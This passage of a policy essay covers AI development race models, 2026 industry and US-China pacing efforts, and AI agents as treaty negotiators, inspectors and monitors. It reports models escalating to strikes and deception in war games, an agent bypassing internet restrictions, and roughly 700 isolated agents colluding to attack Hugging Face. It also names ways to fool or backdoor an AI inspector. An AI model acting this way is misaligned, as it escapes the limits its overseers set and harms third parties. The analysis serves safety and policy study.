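Payne's tournament can't isolate the effect of ability, because his three models come from different companies and also differ in training, size and age. Claude Sonnet 4, the oldest, had the best overall record, with eight wins in twelve games against the others. But the games rewarded escalation, so a model's win record is a poor measure of how well it would serve a real state as a delegate. The games show that some models can predict an opponent, manage a reputation and plan a deception without finding a way out of the conflict.

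Touchent's results for the three Claude models come closer to testing the effect of capability, because one company made all three. Haiku, the smallest, rarely launched. Sonnet launched often, even when its state was already winning. Opus, the largest, launched only when there was no other way to win. Greater capability may have helped Opus tell when a strike was unnecessary, but when Opus was losing, it still destroyed a defenceless country. The models also differ in more than size, so this evidence is only suggestive.

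The same study varied how one model, Sonnet, reasoned. When Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English, the winning state's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When he told it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. In the main experiment, Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and the lives at stake, although the prompt had mentioned neither. What Sonnet considered while reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than how explicitly it reasoned.

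A better test would run models of different ability from the same family through identical crises, repeating each crisis many times. It would also let the models sign enforceable contracts like those in *CoopEval*, which no leader in Payne's games could offer.

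## The race to build advanced AI

The companies that build models like those in Payne's simulated crises are racing each other to develop more capable AI, and so are the United States and China. Each hopes to gain a commercial or military lead by getting there first. An accident along the way could harm all of them, including the careful ones.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

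A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A larger *μ* means skill matters more, so a team gains less by skipping precautions.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), *μ* is 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. This adds about 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff, because its AI works with probability *s*. But its AI also becomes 0.01 more likely to fail in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005.

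A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever *s* is above 0.5, and both teams end up at 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level an enemy that took no precautions would overtake it.

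The table applies these formulas to four races and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Race | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger role for skill. More teams usually raise it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

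Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They note that public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low, as in the table's third row.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

The model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number *m* that sets how decisive a small lead is. A team that is 0.2 ahead after subtracting safety wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 77 per cent if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, this version approaches the original model.

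Public information leads teams to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to cut their precautions to get ahead if it shows they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which assumes high enmity, public information is the safer of the two until *m* reaches about 6. So the warning about openness holds for races in which a small lead nearly settles the result, but not for races in general. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

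Their best historical case is the "missile gap". In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would give up the race. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

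In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. This is a reason to doubt that a developer who fell behind in a real race would drop out.

### Races in which rivals can respond

In both models, the teams choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above this threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

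If the risk is low, both firms race. If the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm that gets ahead will pause until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as arming and restraint are in the stag hunt, so reliable information could be enough to stop the race. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

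*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies, using illustrative numbers. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they put half their computing power into capability research, complete the period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

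The difference comes from how much safety each side demands in return for a month's delay. Gan measures this by the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks in each month. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers this sum by 0.0025, enough to make up for getting the rewards later. A racing company counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. It also risks losing the prize to a rival, which adds another 0.075 to the reduction it needs.

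One company's restraint therefore does fairly little to reduce the risk. If it slows to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four.

Gan's figures are not forecasts, because he takes the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of the competition so that companies race at the assumed speed. But the gap between racing and a common rule remains when he starts instead from a 25 per cent risk, which the rule reduces to 3.8 per cent.

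### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies supported him. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

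Some companies had already paused work on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer delay to its largest planned run. In September the company paused more work on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These companies paused to deal with their own safety problems, and their rivals had no duty to pause too.

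On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, though its audits could lower the risk in other ways. If every company in his model raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would race faster.

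The signatories met US officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release, and that the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military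 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these steps obliges a company or a state to slow down. The measure from those weeks with the clearest legal force was part of the competition. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said after the summit that the two countries could work on safeguards together. But he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

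### A deal that both sides want

To help rivals get further than this, AI agents would have to get the trailing team to agree to stop, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows. Suppose two teams have enmity 0.5, all capabilities are public, and one team leads by 0.2. If they race, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the trailing team agrees to stop, the leader has no reason to take risks and can choose complete safety.

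| What happens | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Laggard stops | 1 | 0.5 |
| Laggard promises to stop but secretly continues | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |

Both sides prefer the deal to the race. But full precautions slow the leader down enough that the laggard can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, so the leader won't slow down unless something stops the laggard from overtaking.

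The leader could also give the laggard an incentive to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact enforces itself because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), such a bargain requires that the gap between them not be too small, since a laggard that is nearly level has more to gain from racing.

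An agent that negotiated these terms would have to estimate what each outcome is worth to both sides and search many combinations of technology, money and restrictions on research. The agent needs relatively little trust because each side can use its own, have its experts check the text, and refuse to sign. A shared mediator that knew both sides' secret limits could find a deal faster, but each side would have reason to lie to it about those limits.

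This job also has the most evidence behind it. Language models negotiated contracts in tests by Wyse and colleagues, traded belongings in Project Deal, and proposed conditional cooperation on arms control in tests by Jensen and colleagues. But those tests were small, and governments would also disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

### Inspecting without taking secrets away

A laggard that has stopped must be able to prove it without handing over its research. A human inspector who reads a rival's code can't forget it. An AI inspector could read the code and training records inside the rival's building, answer one agreed question, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit, and then be erased.

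Both sides would have reason to trust the answer if they had tested the inspector together, agreed on the machine it runs on and restricted its output to yes or no. They would also need proof that the inspector they tested is the one running, a problem that the earlier section on code-reading agents covers. A yes-or-no answer could also confirm that a rival had kept to the limit without revealing how capable its models are. This matters because, in a race where small leads are decisive, learning that the other side is close makes both sides cut back on safety.

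The inspector is the weak point, because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether its maker has trained it to overlook certain violations. The side under inspection could also withhold files or plant text in the others to mislead the inspector. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the closest test, in which models read short game-playing programs that were far simpler than a company's training code.

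### Monitoring compliance

An inspection shows what has happened up to that day, but a treaty needs continuous monitoring, because the sooner cheating is detected, the less the cheat gains. Suppose two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree to work at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed. The cheat gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work if its rival takes a year to notice, but only two weeks if the rival takes a month. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, while a month's head start raises them by only 8 per cent.

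Agents could monitor far more electricity readings, chip records and training logs than human inspectors could. But they would also have to work out what each computing job is for, because, as Gan points out, companies use the same chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Even a fairly small amount of disguised capability research would matter. Gan's common rule allows capability research only 0.06 per cent of computing power, and if every company used 5 per cent, the risk of catastrophe would be 40 per cent.

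Each side could place monitors in the other's data centres. Both sides would approve the monitors, which could send only alarms off site. Arms-control treaties offer a partial precedent, because nuclear and chemical inspectors already visit sensitive sites. But classifying a training run is harder than counting missiles, and none of the experiments in the earlier sections tested agents on this task.

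### Carrying out the response

The treaty has to specify what happens when a monitor reports a violation. The mildest response is to release the other side from its own limits. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can lead firms to pace themselves now. They also mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

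An agent could apply the treaty's rule without hesitation or favouritism, and both sides could read the rule beforehand. The closest tests are the contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues, where software controlled every payoff. An agent enforcing a real treaty would need control over something valuable, such as money in escrow or the supply of chips.

Automatic responses are only as reliable as the alarm that triggers them. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, and any alarm ends the treaty for good, the treaty has only about an even chance of surviving the 69 months of Gan's common rule, even if nobody cheats. If the response is sabotage, a false alarm could start a war. Automation therefore suits small, reversible penalties, with people deciding on anything more severe.

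### How agents could make agreement harder

The same agents that could monitor a treaty can also do AI research. In Gan's model, research is ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start, with the same computing power. At full speed, the second half of the progress comes in about the last 3 of the 18 months, along with three-quarters of the danger. Diplomats who met twice a year to revise the limits might not meet at all during those months.

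Fast research can also change which side is ahead, and so what terms each side will accept. In the deal above, the laggard gets 0.5 for stopping, more than the 0.2 it could expect from a race. If a breakthrough then puts it 0.3 ahead, it could expect 0.6 from racing openly, so it has reason to leave the treaty or demand better terms. The other side can foresee this, which recreates the shift in power that leads to preventive war in Fearon's account. Agents could recalculate fair terms every week, but governments would still have to approve them, and the side that had just gained an advantage would have little reason to hurry.

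Agents have also gone beyond their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

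This is a serious problem for the proposals above, because an AI inspector would work inside a rival's most sensitive systems and rely on isolation to protect the rival's secrets. It also gives cheats an excuse, since a state whose agents ran a forbidden experiment could say they acted on their own, and its rival might be unable to tell whether this was true. A treaty would probably have to hold each side responsible for what its agents do, whatever it intended.

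### Whether verification can keep up

More capable agents should also be better at verification. They could search training records more thoroughly, attack a proposed inspector to find its weaknesses, and help design chips that report how their owners use them. If verification improved as fast as AI research did, faster progress would not by itself rule out a treaty.

Fudenberg and Koh's results support part of this reply. In their model, faster progress on safety, which can include the readiness of institutions, makes it easier to sustain pacing and harder to sustain racing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm moving at full speed.

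Better verification tools also take longer to put into use than better research tools. A company can use a better research agent as soon as it has one, whereas both sides must test and approve a better inspector before either can rely on it. They may also need to install equipment in each other's data centres, which takes time however good the software is. The basic verification tools would therefore have to be ready before the fastest part of the race, since it wouldn't be enough for verification to improve only as fast as research.

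Two rival companies could start testing this without a treaty by letting a jointly chosen agent check a sample of each other's training runs, including some with violations planted by testers. They could then measure how many of those violations the agent missed, how often it raised a false alarm and how much confidential information it revealed.
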